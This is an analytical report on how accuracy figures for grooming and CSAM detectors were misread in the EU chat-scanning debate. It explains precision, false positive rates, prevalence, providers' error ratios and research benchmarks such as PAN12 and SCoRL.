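Supporters of scanning say that grooming detectors are about 90% accurate, meaning that about 10% of flags are false alarms. Critics say that the detectors are wrong about 10% of the time, and some apply that rate to every message sent. On a large service, the two calculations can give false-alarm counts that differ by a factor of a million.

### Where the 88% came from

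According to the US digital rights group EFF, Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote in a 2022 blog post that grooming detection would be 88% accurate "before human review". The figure appears in one sentence of the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment. Microsoft had reported 88% accuracy for its Project Artemis grooming detection tool on its own services. The Commission did not explain what it meant by accuracy. The children's charity Terre des Hommes later repeated the figure in a factsheet, citing the Commission.

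Microsoft itself recommended "against reliance on this figure when discussing EU policy", according to *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, a guide to the bill by the children's rights organisation CRIN. The company said the figure described one English-language technique, which it had trained on a small set of known cases. EDRi's *Commissioner Johansson cannot be trusted with the EU’s proposed CSA Regulation* reports that in 2022 the Commission admitted, in answer to a freedom of information request, that it had never verified the suppliers' figures.

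According to Microsoft's information sheet, each company that uses the tool sets its own threshold, so a single percentage cannot describe the tool. The Commission did not give the threshold behind the 88% figure.

The figure is most likely precision. A company that uses a detector can measure precision by having reviewers check the flags, but to measure recall or the false positive rate it would also have to read a large sample of unflagged conversations. The phrase "before human review" also fits precision, since reviewers see only the flags. Still, Microsoft mentioned a small data set, so the figure could have come from a laboratory test.

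### One flag in ten or one message in ten

The German government sent the Commission questions about the bill, and the news site netzpolitik.org published the leaked answers. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who opposed the bill, summarised them in *Leak on chat control*. According to Breyer, the Commission expected one in ten conversations flagged for grooming to have no criminal relevance, which is a precision of 90%. He says the error rate came from the manufacturer, so the 90% is probably Microsoft's 88%, rounded.

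Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge and Edinburgh, understood the 10% differently. Computer Weekly's *Protecting children by scanning encrypted messages is ‘magical thinking’, says Cambridge professor* reports his argument that the Commission had assumed 10% false positives, which would mean a billion false alarms a day. To get a billion, he must have treated the 10% as a false positive rate and applied it to about ten billion messages a day.

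Suppose, as heise online did, that one message in a million is harmful. A detector that finds 90% of harmful messages would find 9,000 among ten billion messages. It would also raise 1,000 false alarms if nine in ten of its flags are right, but about a billion if it wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages.

The next table applies each possible meaning of "90%" to the ten million conversations used earlier, of which 1,000 are grooming. The first two rows assume 90% recall.

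| What "90%" means | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of flags are grooming | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The detector leaves 90% of harmless conversations unflagged | 900 | 999,900 | 0.09% |
| It classifies 90% of all conversations correctly | at most 1,000 | at least 999,000 | at most 0.1% |
| It flags 90% of the grooming | 900 | unknown | unknown |

The leaked reply supports the first row. Breyer had no motive to make the Commission's figure look better than it was, and he applied the one-in-ten figure to flagged conversations. Anderson's figure of a billion does not follow from the reply.

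Anderson also thought it difficult to get error rates much below 5 to 10% with software that analyses only text. CRIN cites a similar estimate and multiplies it by a billion messages a day to get 50 to 100 million false alarms. If detectors flag 5% of harmless conversations and 90% of grooming conversations, they could reach the Commission's precision of 90% only if a third of all conversations were grooming, which would not happen on any ordinary service. So Anderson may have misread the reply and still have been right to expect far too many false alarms. His total is probably still too high, because he multiplied by messages and Microsoft's tool rates whole conversations.

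Breyer's own calculation makes a different mistake, using a grooming detector's error rate to estimate errors in reports that were mostly about other material. He took 10% of the 29 million reports that providers' software was already producing each year and concluded that the law would wrongly disclose more than 3 million chats and photos annually. He was right to apply the 10% to reports, but hardly any of them concerned grooming at the time. Of the 1.5 million reports concerning the EU that NCMEC received in 2022, only about 7,700 were for grooming, according to the European Commission.

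### Why people mix up the percentages

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 grooming conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, and it classifies 900 of each correctly. Its recall and accuracy are both 90%. It flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are grooming, so its precision is also 90%. Someone who works only with balanced test sets like this one could confuse the three measures without noticing. At the same error rates, precision falls below the other two once grooming becomes rarer than harmless conversation.

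In both of its reports on the interim law, in 2023 and 2025, the Commission confused precision with the false positive rate. It wrote that Thorn's image classifier can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The false positive rate cannot be worked out from precision alone. At 80% recall, both figures could be true only if about 11% of the scanned files were abuse. Microsoft identified about one item in 366,000 as abuse in 2023. At that prevalence, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.2%.

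A European Commission infographic (2023) gives an "accuracy rate" of up to 99.9%, apparently for new images and grooming together. This matches the precision of Thorn's classifier in bench tests on images.

Critics make similar mistakes. EDRi describes a claimed 99.99% as precision, then calculates that scanning 450 million WhatsApp images a day would produce 45,000 false alerts, which treats the figure as a false positive rate of 0.01%. If it were precision, 45,000 false alerts would require 450 million flags, one for every image sent. EFF calls Johansson's "above 90%" figure for scanner accuracy a false positive rate, which would mean flagging almost everything.

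The European Parliament's impact assessment, which CRIN quotes, describes a scenario in which Thorn's classifier scans a billion messages a day, 10,000 of them containing CSAM. The classifier would find 8,000 of those. The study also assumed that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of all messages, or a million a day. At the 99.9% precision quoted by the Commission, those 8,000 correct detections would come with eight false alarms a day. The two estimates for the same software differ by a factor of 125,000, and neither comes from a measurement on real messages.

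### The providers' error ratios

The interim law does not define the error ratio that providers must publish, and the European Commission's 2025 report shows that the companies calculated it in quite different ways:

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all hash matches |
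| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored or actions reversed, divided by all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals |
| Microsoft | none | none | Not enough data, according to the company |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, divided by all flags |

The Commission had adopted a standard form for these reports in November 2024, but the companies did not use it, arguing that it came too late in the reporting period.

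Google's and Yubo's ratios are the share of flags that are false, which is 100% minus precision. Google's figure covers only hash matching, although the company also uses a classifier to look for new images. Yubo's figure covers learned detectors, and the Commission's table is unclear about whether that means grooming alone or grooming and new images together. Ranking the companies by this table would mean comparing hash matching with a much harder task.

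Meta's ratio depends on its users. A false alarm enters it only if Meta acts on the item, the user appeals and Meta then reverses its decision. Everything that nobody appeals counts as correct. The ratio is therefore the share of items that users appealed, multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeeded. The Commission's two reports contain enough data to separate the two:

| Year | Items appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Ratio |
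|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.44% | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 2023 | 7.1% | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| 2024 | 5.1% | 2.3% | 0.12% |

Meta's reported error ratio rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2023 because users appealed about 16 times as often, even though a smaller share of appeals succeeded. If nobody had appealed, the ratio would have been zero. The share of successful appeals is not an error rate either, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose items Meta removed. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2023 report that ratios of this kind do not necessarily match what statisticians mean by false positives.

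LinkedIn's 0% is not a measurement at all, since zero appeals divided into zero reversals gives no answer. The company also supplied better data for the second half of 2021, and they give three very different results:

- Nobody appealed, so the ratio LinkedIn reported was 0%.
- Reviewers checked 75 files as possible CSAM and confirmed 31, so 59% of those files were false alarms.
- LinkedIn had processed 8 million images and videos from the EU, so the 44 unconfirmed files give a false positive rate of about 0.0006%, or one in 180,000.

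A supporter of scanning could quote the 0.0006% and a critic the 59%, and both figures would be correct descriptions of the same 44 files. EFF and EDRi both attribute the 59% to PhotoDNA, which is doubtful because 25 of the 31 confirmed files were previously unknown material. Hash matching cannot find such material, so some of the 75 files must have reached the reviewers in another way.

All these ratios also depend on the company's own judgement of what counts as an error. EFF describes two fathers in the United States who photographed their small sons' genital infections for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, its employees failed to catch the mistake, and the company reported both men. The police cleared them, but Google refused to restore the account of the one whose appeal EFF describes. His case would count as correct in Google's ratio, because the reviewers had confirmed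 the flag, and in Meta's, because his appeal failed.

### Yubo's precision on another service

Yubo's 87% in 2024 is the most useful published figure for grooming, because it is a precision and comes from a learned detector in real use. Yubo calls it "accuracy" but defines it as the share of flags that reviewers confirmed. It applies only to Yubo, though. With 87 true flags for every 13 false ones, the odds that a flag is true are 6.7 to 1. On a service where grooming is 100 times rarer, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have odds of 0.067 to 1. That is a precision of about 6%, or about 15 false alarms for each true flag.

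If grooming is rare on both services, and k times rarer on the second, the calculation takes one step:

new precision ≈ old precision / (old precision + k × (1 − old precision))

A precision of 87% falls to 40% if grooming is ten times rarer than in the test data, and to about 0.7% if it is a thousand times rarer.

Yubo probably does have a high prevalence. Grooming needs a child, and Yubo's users are mostly young, while many conversations on a general messaging service involve only adults. People also use Yubo to meet strangers, whereas on WhatsApp they mostly write to people they already know. An adult who is looking for children to groom has good reason to choose an app like Yubo. A hundredfold difference between services is not far-fetched. In 2024 Microsoft identified about one item in 369,000 as CSAM, while LinkedIn found a single file among 24 million images and videos. (These figures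 are for images, and LinkedIn's rests on one case.)

Nobody outside the company can tell how good Yubo's detector is, because Yubo has not published how many conversations it scans. A precision of 87% implies a likelihood ratio of about 660 if one in 100 of those conversations is grooming, and about 67,000 if one in 10,000 is, which would take a far better detector.

The calculation also assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same on the new service, and it may not. An app full of adults' sexual conversations would probably produce more false alarms than Yubo. But flirting between teenagers may be harder to tell from grooming than most of what adults write. A detector trained in one language may do much worse in another.

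Yubo's improvement from 80% in 2023 to 87% in 2024 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The number of grooming cases it reported fell 45%, from 6,780 to 3,742. A higher threshold would produce fewer flags and make a larger share of them correct, but a better detector or a change in who uses the app might also explain the pattern.

Breyer argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that error rates of 13 to 20% mean scanning flags thousands of innocent users. If the cases Yubo reported are its confirmed flags, Yubo raised about 1,900 false alarms in 2023 and 700 in 2024, so he is right for the two years combined. A larger service with the same precision could raise far more.

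### Accuracy, ROC area and F1

Researchers often summarise a detector by its accuracy, the share of all test conversations it classified correctly. Immediately after Yubo's 87%, the Commission's 2025 report cites a review of research in which machine-learning methods reached 92% accuracy at detecting grooming. The two figures measure different things, so the higher one does not show a better detector. In the ten-million example, a detector that correctly classified 92% of grooming conversations and 92% of harmless ones would find 920 grooming cases and raise about 800,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.1%.

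The detector in that example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its scores on two different test sets are:

| Measure | Half the conversations are grooming | One in 10,000 is grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Accuracy equals prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate). When grooming is rare, the first term is close to zero, and accuracy is roughly 100% minus the false positive rate. This is why accuracy rises in the table while precision falls sharply.

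The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen grooming conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores conversations at random and 1 for a perfect one. Prevalence does not affect the area, so the same detector has the same area on both test sets. The area is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not measure how many flags will be true.

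The area under the ROC curve can hide the part of the curve that matters most for rare harms. Suppose one detector scores 90% of grooming conversations above every harmless one and scores the other 10% at random. A second detector scores every grooming conversation above 95% of the harmless ones, but the remaining 5% look so much like grooming that they score higher still. Both have an area of 0.95. Among ten million conversations, 1,000 of them grooming, the first can find 900 cases without a false alarm, while the second raises about 500,000 false alarms before it finds any.

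F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Because it includes precision, it depends on the prevalence in the test set, and the same detector's F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.02 in the table. A published F1 from a balanced test therefore can't be applied to a messaging service. F1 also gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight. Few people on either side of the dispute would accept that a reviewer reading one harmless chat is as bad as a groomer going undetected.

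## How rare harmful conversations are, and what is being counted

Calculating a detector's precision requires knowing how common its target is, and nobody has a good estimate for grooming in private messages. The rate of one in 10,000 in the ten-million example was an assumed round number, and heise online's one harmful message in a million was also an assumption. The published figures come from providers' detectors, reports to NCMEC and surveys of young people. These sources count different things, and most have no usable denominator.

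### What detectors find

Microsoft comes closest to publishing a prevalence, though only for CSAM. The European Commission's figure for 2023 and 2024, one item in about 370,000 (0.00027%), is the share of files that Microsoft's software recognised as CSAM. If the software finds a tenth of the CSAM on Microsoft's services, the true prevalence is ten times higher.

File counts also include copies. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, but only 13.9 million were distinct, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Pictures of one abused child have been found more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Prevalence per file is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims or of people sharing the files.

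The best-known detector count for grooming comes from Meta. In June 2020 Malia Andrus, who worked on child safety there, wrote in an internal email that about 500,000 victims a day received sexually inappropriate messages in English-speaking markets alone. The email surfaced in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. FOX 29's *Meta researcher warned of 500K child exploitation cases daily* quotes Meta's reply that the number did not refer to individual victims, because the measurement used overly wide criteria and "counted many benign interactions". Meta says the number fell significantly once it refined the technology. The company has an interest in saying so, but a detector with loose criteria for a rare harm would produce this kind of overcount.

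Andrus expected the true situation to be worse. Meta's software looked for victims among accounts it classified as children's, and when users had lied about their age, its age prediction nearly always matched the false age. The count could therefore include many harmless conversations and still miss real victims. Newshub's *Internal Meta documents reveal scale of child sexual harassment problem* (2024) reported another internal Meta estimate, that 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on its platforms.

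### What reports to NCMEC count

NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. Grooming itself is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold in two years. The figures count reports, and NCMEC does not publish how many conversations the companies scanned to produce them.

Part of the rise is due to the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that requires American companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Enticement reports worldwide reached 1.4 million in 2025, up 158% from 2024, and NCMEC says the Act affected the number. The effect on trafficking reports is clearer. Platforms sent 8,480 in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which calls the later figure more realistic. But the EU's grooming reports had already quadrupled in 2023, before the Act, so companies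 must also have been searching more, or differently.

Reports can also fall when abuse does not. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services dropped from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide drop in reports to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse.

No comparable count exists for extremism. The closest is NCMEC's category of "sadistic online exploitation", in which violent online groups push children to harm themselves and others. NCMEC received more than 3,000 of these reports in 2025, out of 21.3 million reports of all kinds, and attributes most of the increase in the category to better reporting by companies. The category covers violent groups that exploit children sexually, so it leaves out most of what governments mean by extremism. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how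 many private messages contain extremist recruitment. Any precision calculated for an extremism detector therefore rests on a guess, as Schneier's did when he assumed ten terrorist plots a year.

### What young people say in surveys

Surveys can include cases that no company detected. Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Light Index*, pooled representative surveys from around the world for Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh. They estimate that 6.7% of children experienced online solicitation in the past year, and that 26.6% of people experience it before they turn 18.

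Solicitation in these surveys is much broader than grooming. It ranges from a casual sexual question to a long conversation that ends with the child sending pictures. Most of the surveys did not record who the sender was, so it may have been a classmate, and some included messages that may have been sent to many people at once. A narrower definition gives a smaller number. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022), in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, surveyed 2,639 people and found that 15.6% had experienced some form of online child sexual abuse, but only 5.4% had experienced online grooming by an adult.

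Estimates depend on the method as much as on the definition. Scimex's *1 in 12 kids exposed to online sexual exploitation or abuse* reported that an earlier version of the Childlight analysis, published in 2025, put solicitation at 12.5%. Stevenson and colleagues warn that the apparent fall since their first index comes from a change in their statistical methods, not in children's lives.

Arturo Bejar, a former head of safety engineering at Facebook who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, told the US Senate that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app within the previous seven days (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). The research team's first figure was 24.4%. Even 13% is higher than the share reported above for the whole internet over a full year, so the two surveys must have asked about different things or questioned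 very different groups of children.

Bejar also described research at Facebook before 2015 into the posts and messages that upset teenagers. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers. So even a perfect survey would not give the share of conversations that a reviewer reading only the text would label as abuse.

### From children per year to conversations

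A survey gives a share of children over a year, whereas the formula for precision needs a share of whatever the detector scores. Converting one into the other takes several numbers that providers do not publish:

prevalence per conversation = (children on the service × share approached there each year × harmful conversations per approached child) / all conversations in the year

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are children. Each user has 100 two-person conversations a year, which makes 50 million conversations of 50 messages each. Suppose also that 6.7% of the children are solicited on this service, once each, and that five of the 50 messages in each of those conversations are openly sexual. The last column gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate *for that unit*.

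| Unit | Total in a year | Harmful | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 100,000 | 6,700 | 1 in 15 | 87% |
| User | 1 million | 6,700 | 1 in 149 | 38% |
| Conversation | 50 million | 6,700 | 1 in 7,500 | 1.2% |
| Message | 2.5 billion | 33,500 | 1 in 75,000 | 0.1% |

The abuse is the same in every row, but the prevalence differs by a factor of 5,000 between the first row and the last. Someone who put the survey's 6.7% straight into the formula would conclude that most flags from a detector scoring conversations are correct, when 99 in 100 are false alarms.

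The prevalence in the conversation row is close to the one in 10,000 of the earlier example, but it changes easily with the assumptions. If only a tenth of the solicitation happens on this service, the prevalence falls to one in 75,000. Leaving out approaches by other children lowers it further, and counting several harmful conversations for each child raises it.

The message row also depends on which messages count as harmful. In *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of research on grooming, An, Silva and colleagues note that the early stages of grooming are hard to recognise without context. A message such as "How was school?" may be part of one of them. If all 50 messages count as harmful, prevalence per message is ten times higher than in the table, and a detector that scores single messages will miss most of them. A provider that scores whole conversations avoids this problem,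 but it has to decide when one conversation ends and the next begins.

### False flags over a user's messages

The table assumes the same false positive rate for each unit, which no real detector would have. A detector that scores small units gets many chances to flag the same person. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it never flags any of a user's n harmless messages is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. So

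chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless messages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. An average user sends that many in about six weeks at the rate heise online assumed for Germany, about 24 WhatsApp messages a day per person. After 5,000 messages, the chance is over 99%. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 messages, the detector could wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000.

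By the same formula, a user who has 100 harmless conversations a year has a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once if the detector's false positive rate is 1%. A provider that describes its detector as "99% right about harmless conversations" could therefore flag most of its innocent users within a year.

### Why errors cluster

In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. If it mistakes one couple's sexual messages for grooming, it will probably make the same mistake the next evening. A teenager who flirts online, or an uncle who writes to his niece every day, will also trigger repeated false alarms.

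When false flags cluster on certain users, the total number stays the same but fewer people receive them. Suppose 10,000 innocent users send 1,000 messages each, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those 10 million messages, or 10,000. If the errors are independent, about 6,300 users get at least one false flag. If all the errors fall on the 200 users whose messages most resemble grooming, only 2% of users are affected, but they get 50 flags each on average.

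Critics who quote the 63% therefore probably overstate how many people a detector would flag, but the people it flags are worse off. With independent errors, a provider could safely treat ten flags on one account as strong evidence, because only about one in ten million innocent users in this example would get that many. With clustered errors, all 200 of the unlucky users would get at least ten flags.

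Mistakes can also cluster around particular content or events. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified that Meta had reported viral and meme content "over and over again" (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). One misjudged meme can produce thousands of reports. Meta's *False Positive Volume* says that major events and adversarial attacks can temporarily increase the number of wrong decisions.

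Clustering also makes a detector's false positive rate harder to measure. A test on 100,000 harmless messages from 100 people covers only those people's ways of talking. If 2% of people cause all the false positives, there is a 13% chance that the test includes none of them and finds no false positives.

### Working back from flags to prevalence

A provider knows how many units it flags, so it might hope to calculate the prevalence from that. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, using a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The share of units that a detector flags is the denominator of the formula for precision:

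flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Collecting the two terms that contain prevalence gives

flag rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 1.2% of conversations, and its developer measured a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. The estimated share of harmful conversations is (1.2 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.22%. But if the false positive rate on this service is really 1.2%, the estimate is zero and all the flags are false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1.3%, the estimate is negative, which means at least one of the inputs is wrong.

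An error in recall distorts the prevalence estimate less than an error in the false positive rate. If recall is 45% instead of 90%, the estimate doubles to 0.45%. An error in the false positive rate shifts the estimate by slightly more than the error itself, however small the prevalence is. A detector's flag count therefore cannot measure a prevalence well below the uncertainty in its false positive rate.

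This limit is severe for grooming. The detector in the ten-million example raises 100,890 flags when 1,000 conversations are grooming, and would raise 100,000 if none were. To estimate that prevalence to within half its value, the provider would need to know the false positive rate to within about 0.005 percentage points. Even if errors were independent, measuring the rate that precisely would take a test on some 15 million conversations known to be harmless, more than the ten million on the service.

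In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector to scan stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow official economic announcements, then checked its flags against the official dates. In one group of 1,569 business days, 10.5% had an announcement and the detector flagged 38%. Its recall was 66%, and they had calculated from its design that its false positive rate should be 36.1%. With those inputs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 6.3%. The actual false positive rate on those days was 34.7%, so an error of 1.4 percentage points made the prevalence estimate about 40% too low.

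If reviewers read every flag and judge correctly, the provider can estimate prevalence without knowing the false positive rate, by dividing the confirmed cases by the number of units it scanned. This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out cases the detector missed. Yubo, whose moderators confirm most of its grooming flags, could publish such a figure if it disclosed how many conversations it scans.

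To find the missed cases, people would have to read a random sample of all conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves grooming, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten such conversations, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100,000. Reviewers would have to read almost 100,000 harmless private conversations to get this estimate.

### One prevalence does not fit every service

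Even an accurate estimate of prevalence would apply only to the service, users and period it came from. SecurityBrief UK reports that Childlight's estimates of past-year solicitation range from 4.1% of children in North America to 9.7% in East and Southern Africa, with 7.4% in Western Europe. Older teenagers generally face a higher risk of grooming than younger children, according to An and colleagues. Offenders move children from social media and games to private or encrypted chats, according to the NSPCC, so one service may carry only the friendly beginning of a conversation that turns abusive on another.

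The counts also change quickly. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 281,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children in the first quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. In the third quarter they sent over 486,000, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Whether offenders' behavior or Meta's detection changed, precision measured in the first quarter might not have held in the third.

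Huang and colleagues measured how much differences in prevalence matter for a single detector. On days when the US Federal Reserve had scheduled an announcement (100% prevalence), none of the detector's flags was false. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had an announcement, 9% were false. On business days with a prevalence of 10.5%, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision (the share of flags that are correct) of the first two groups gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third, but the actual figure was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, applied with the third group's own prevalence and recall, gives 17.7%.

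## What tests of grooming and extremism detectors have shown

Precision depends on how common the harm is and on the detector's likelihood ratio, which researchers measure on labelled conversations. In these tests the best grooming detectors find about 99% of the grooming. Few studies report a false positive rate, but the rates that can be calculated from other scores are mostly between 0.3% and 5%. If one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, even a false positive rate of 0.3% would make 97% of flags wrong. The test conversations are unlike most private messages, so the false positive rate on a real service could be higher or lower.

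### Decoys and strangers

Real grooming conversations are hard to obtain. In several countries it is illegal to hold logs of sexual chats with children outside a criminal investigation. Most researchers therefore use chats published by Perverted Justice, a watchdog group whose adult decoys posed as children online.

The best-known test set, PAN12, comes from a 2012 competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, explain that its grooming conversations are decoy chats from Perverted Justice, while the harmless ones come from other places, including sexual chats from Omegle, a website that connected strangers. About 3% of the conversations include a groomer. The organisers labelled conversations by source, not content, so an Omegle chat can count as harmless even if one of the people in it really was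 grooming a child. Flagging that person would count as a false alarm. A detector would also score very well just by learning to recognise Perverted Justice chats.

Three researchers built the PANC dataset in 2021 to test how early a detector can flag grooming. It combines complete decoy chats with harmless conversations from PAN12. The PAN12 organisers had cut the harmless conversations into segments, at 25 minutes or at a change of topic. A detector tested on PANC is therefore given the whole of a grooming chat but only a few minutes of a harmless one.

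On PAN12, Hamm and McKeever trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to identify groomers, and it reached an F1 score of 0.99. A detector with that score could still raise mostly false alarms on a service where grooming is rare. Suppose a detector has 99% precision and 99% recall on a test set in which 3% of conversations are grooming. Its false positive rate is about 0.03%, and at a prevalence of one in 10,000 its precision would fall to about 24%. Researchers who use PAN12 also often remove group chats and conversations in which either person sent fewer than seven messages, because short chats contain too little to judge. A provider that did the same would leave those conversations unscanned.

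### The same detector at 47.5% and 81.9%

A study that tested one detector twice shows most clearly how the mix of conversations affects precision. In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) built SCoRL, a detector that reads a chat one turn at a time and can raise the alarm at any point. Most turns in a grooming chat are ordinary talk, so the researchers trained it on labels for individual turns. They then rewarded it for raising the alarm early and penalised it for raising the alarm before the groomer had done anything risky, such as bringing up sex or trying to arrange a meeting.

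SCoRL was tested on PANC's 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones, and then on the same 69 grooming chats with 690 of the normal ones, picked at random to give 10 normal chats for every grooming chat.

| | Full test | Thinned test |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats | 69 | 69 |
| Normal chats | 11,733 | 690 |
| Reported recall | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Reported precision | 47.5% | 81.9% |
| False alarms in normal chats | 56 | 4 |
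| False positive rate | 0.48% | 0.58% |

The last two rows follow from the published scores. SCoRL made mistakes at about the same rate in both tests. Its precision was much higher in the thinned test because there were one-seventeenth as many normal chats for it to flag by mistake.

The reported precision is also stricter than usual, because An, Ryu and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if SCoRL raised it at a risky turn. SCoRL flagged 68 of the 69 grooming chats, but nine of these alarms came at a harmless turn and counted as errors. Counting every flagged grooming chat as correct gives a precision of 55% in the full test and 94% in the thinned one.

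Neither figure would hold on a messaging service. With a false positive rate of 0.48%, SCoRL would find about 986 of the 1,000 grooming conversations in the ten-million example and raise about 47,700 false alarms, a precision of 2%. SCoRL still improves on earlier detectors. The best system from 2021 flagged all 69 grooming chats in the same test but raised about 250 false alarms.

A simpler version of the new detector, without the rewards for good timing, also flagged all 69 and raised only about 40 false alarms. An, Ryu and colleagues ranked it below SCoRL because 47 of its 69 correct flags came before anything risky happened. A provider that wants the fewest false alarms per groomer found would prefer the simpler version, but a provider that must show a reviewer why it flagged a chat would have reason to prefer SCoRL.

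### 2,050 turns against 36

The grooming chats in this test average 2,050 turns, and the normal chats average 36. A detector that can raise the alarm at any turn therefore has, on average, about 57 times as many chances to flag a grooming chat as a normal one. This probably makes recall higher than it would be on short grooming chats, and it certainly makes the false positive rate lower than it would be on long normal chats.

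SCoRL raised 56 false alarms in 11,733 normal chats containing about 420,000 turns, or about one false alarm per 7,500 turns. If its errors were independent, a harmless chat of 2,050 turns would have a 24% chance of triggering a false alarm. Friends and families easily exchange that many messages. At a false positive rate of 24% and a prevalence of one in 10,000, precision would be about 0.04%.

The real figure would probably be better than that, because a detector's errors cluster on certain people and most long chats between friends would never trigger it. But the test cannot show how much better, since it includes no long harmless chats. The effect on recall is also uncertain. On average, SCoRL raised the alarm within the first 20% of a grooming chat. In a chat of 2,050 turns, that could be as late as turn 410, which is more than ten times the length of a typical normal chat in the test.

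### The 92% accuracy figure

*Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. It compared 11 machine-learning methods, mostly tested on PAN12 and other Perverted Justice chats. The multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, had the highest accuracy, 92%, the same figure the European Commission quoted in 2025. The method's precision was only 81%.

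Specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, is the measure that matters most for rare harms, but it is almost absent from this research. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it appeared only once in the studies, whereas F1 appeared 115 times.

Support vector machines, an older method that had the best F1 score, averaged 88% accuracy, 86% precision and 74% recall. One can estimate the false positive rate from these scores.

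1. The detector misses 26% of the grooming, which is 0.26x of all conversations.
2. It finds 0.74x. With 86% precision, there are 14 false alarms for every 86 true flags, which makes 0.12x.
3. Together the errors are 0.38x, and 88% accuracy means they make up 12% of all conversations. So x is about 32%.
4. The false alarms are then 3.8% of all conversations. The harmless conversations are 68%, so the false positive rate is about 5.5%.

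The estimate is rough because the three averages come from different sets of studies. It falls in the range of 5 to 10% that Ross Anderson thought software using text alone would find hard to beat. If one conversation in 10,000 were grooming, it would mean about 750 false alarms for each true flag. The averages also imply that almost one-third of the test data was grooming, which is why precision could reach 86%.

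### Coded language and real victims

Nearly all the positive examples are decoy chats, so high recall shows that a detector can find men who talk to decoys, but it is less clear whether it would find men who talk to children. Adults who pretend to be children may answer differently from real children. *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) also examines 24 Perverted Justice chats, and the offender made the first approach in all of them.

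Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, compared offenders' chats with real victims, police officers and decoys. Human annotators had marked grooming tactics in the chats, such as flattery, demands for secrecy or requests for pictures. Bihani and Rayz used the number of tactics in each four-message passage to grade it as moderate, significant or severe, then trained language models to predict the grade. The models' F1 scores were 0.83 to 0.90 on moderate passages. Their scores on significant passages were 0.39 to 0.43 for chats with real victims and 0.26 or 0.27 for chats with decoys.

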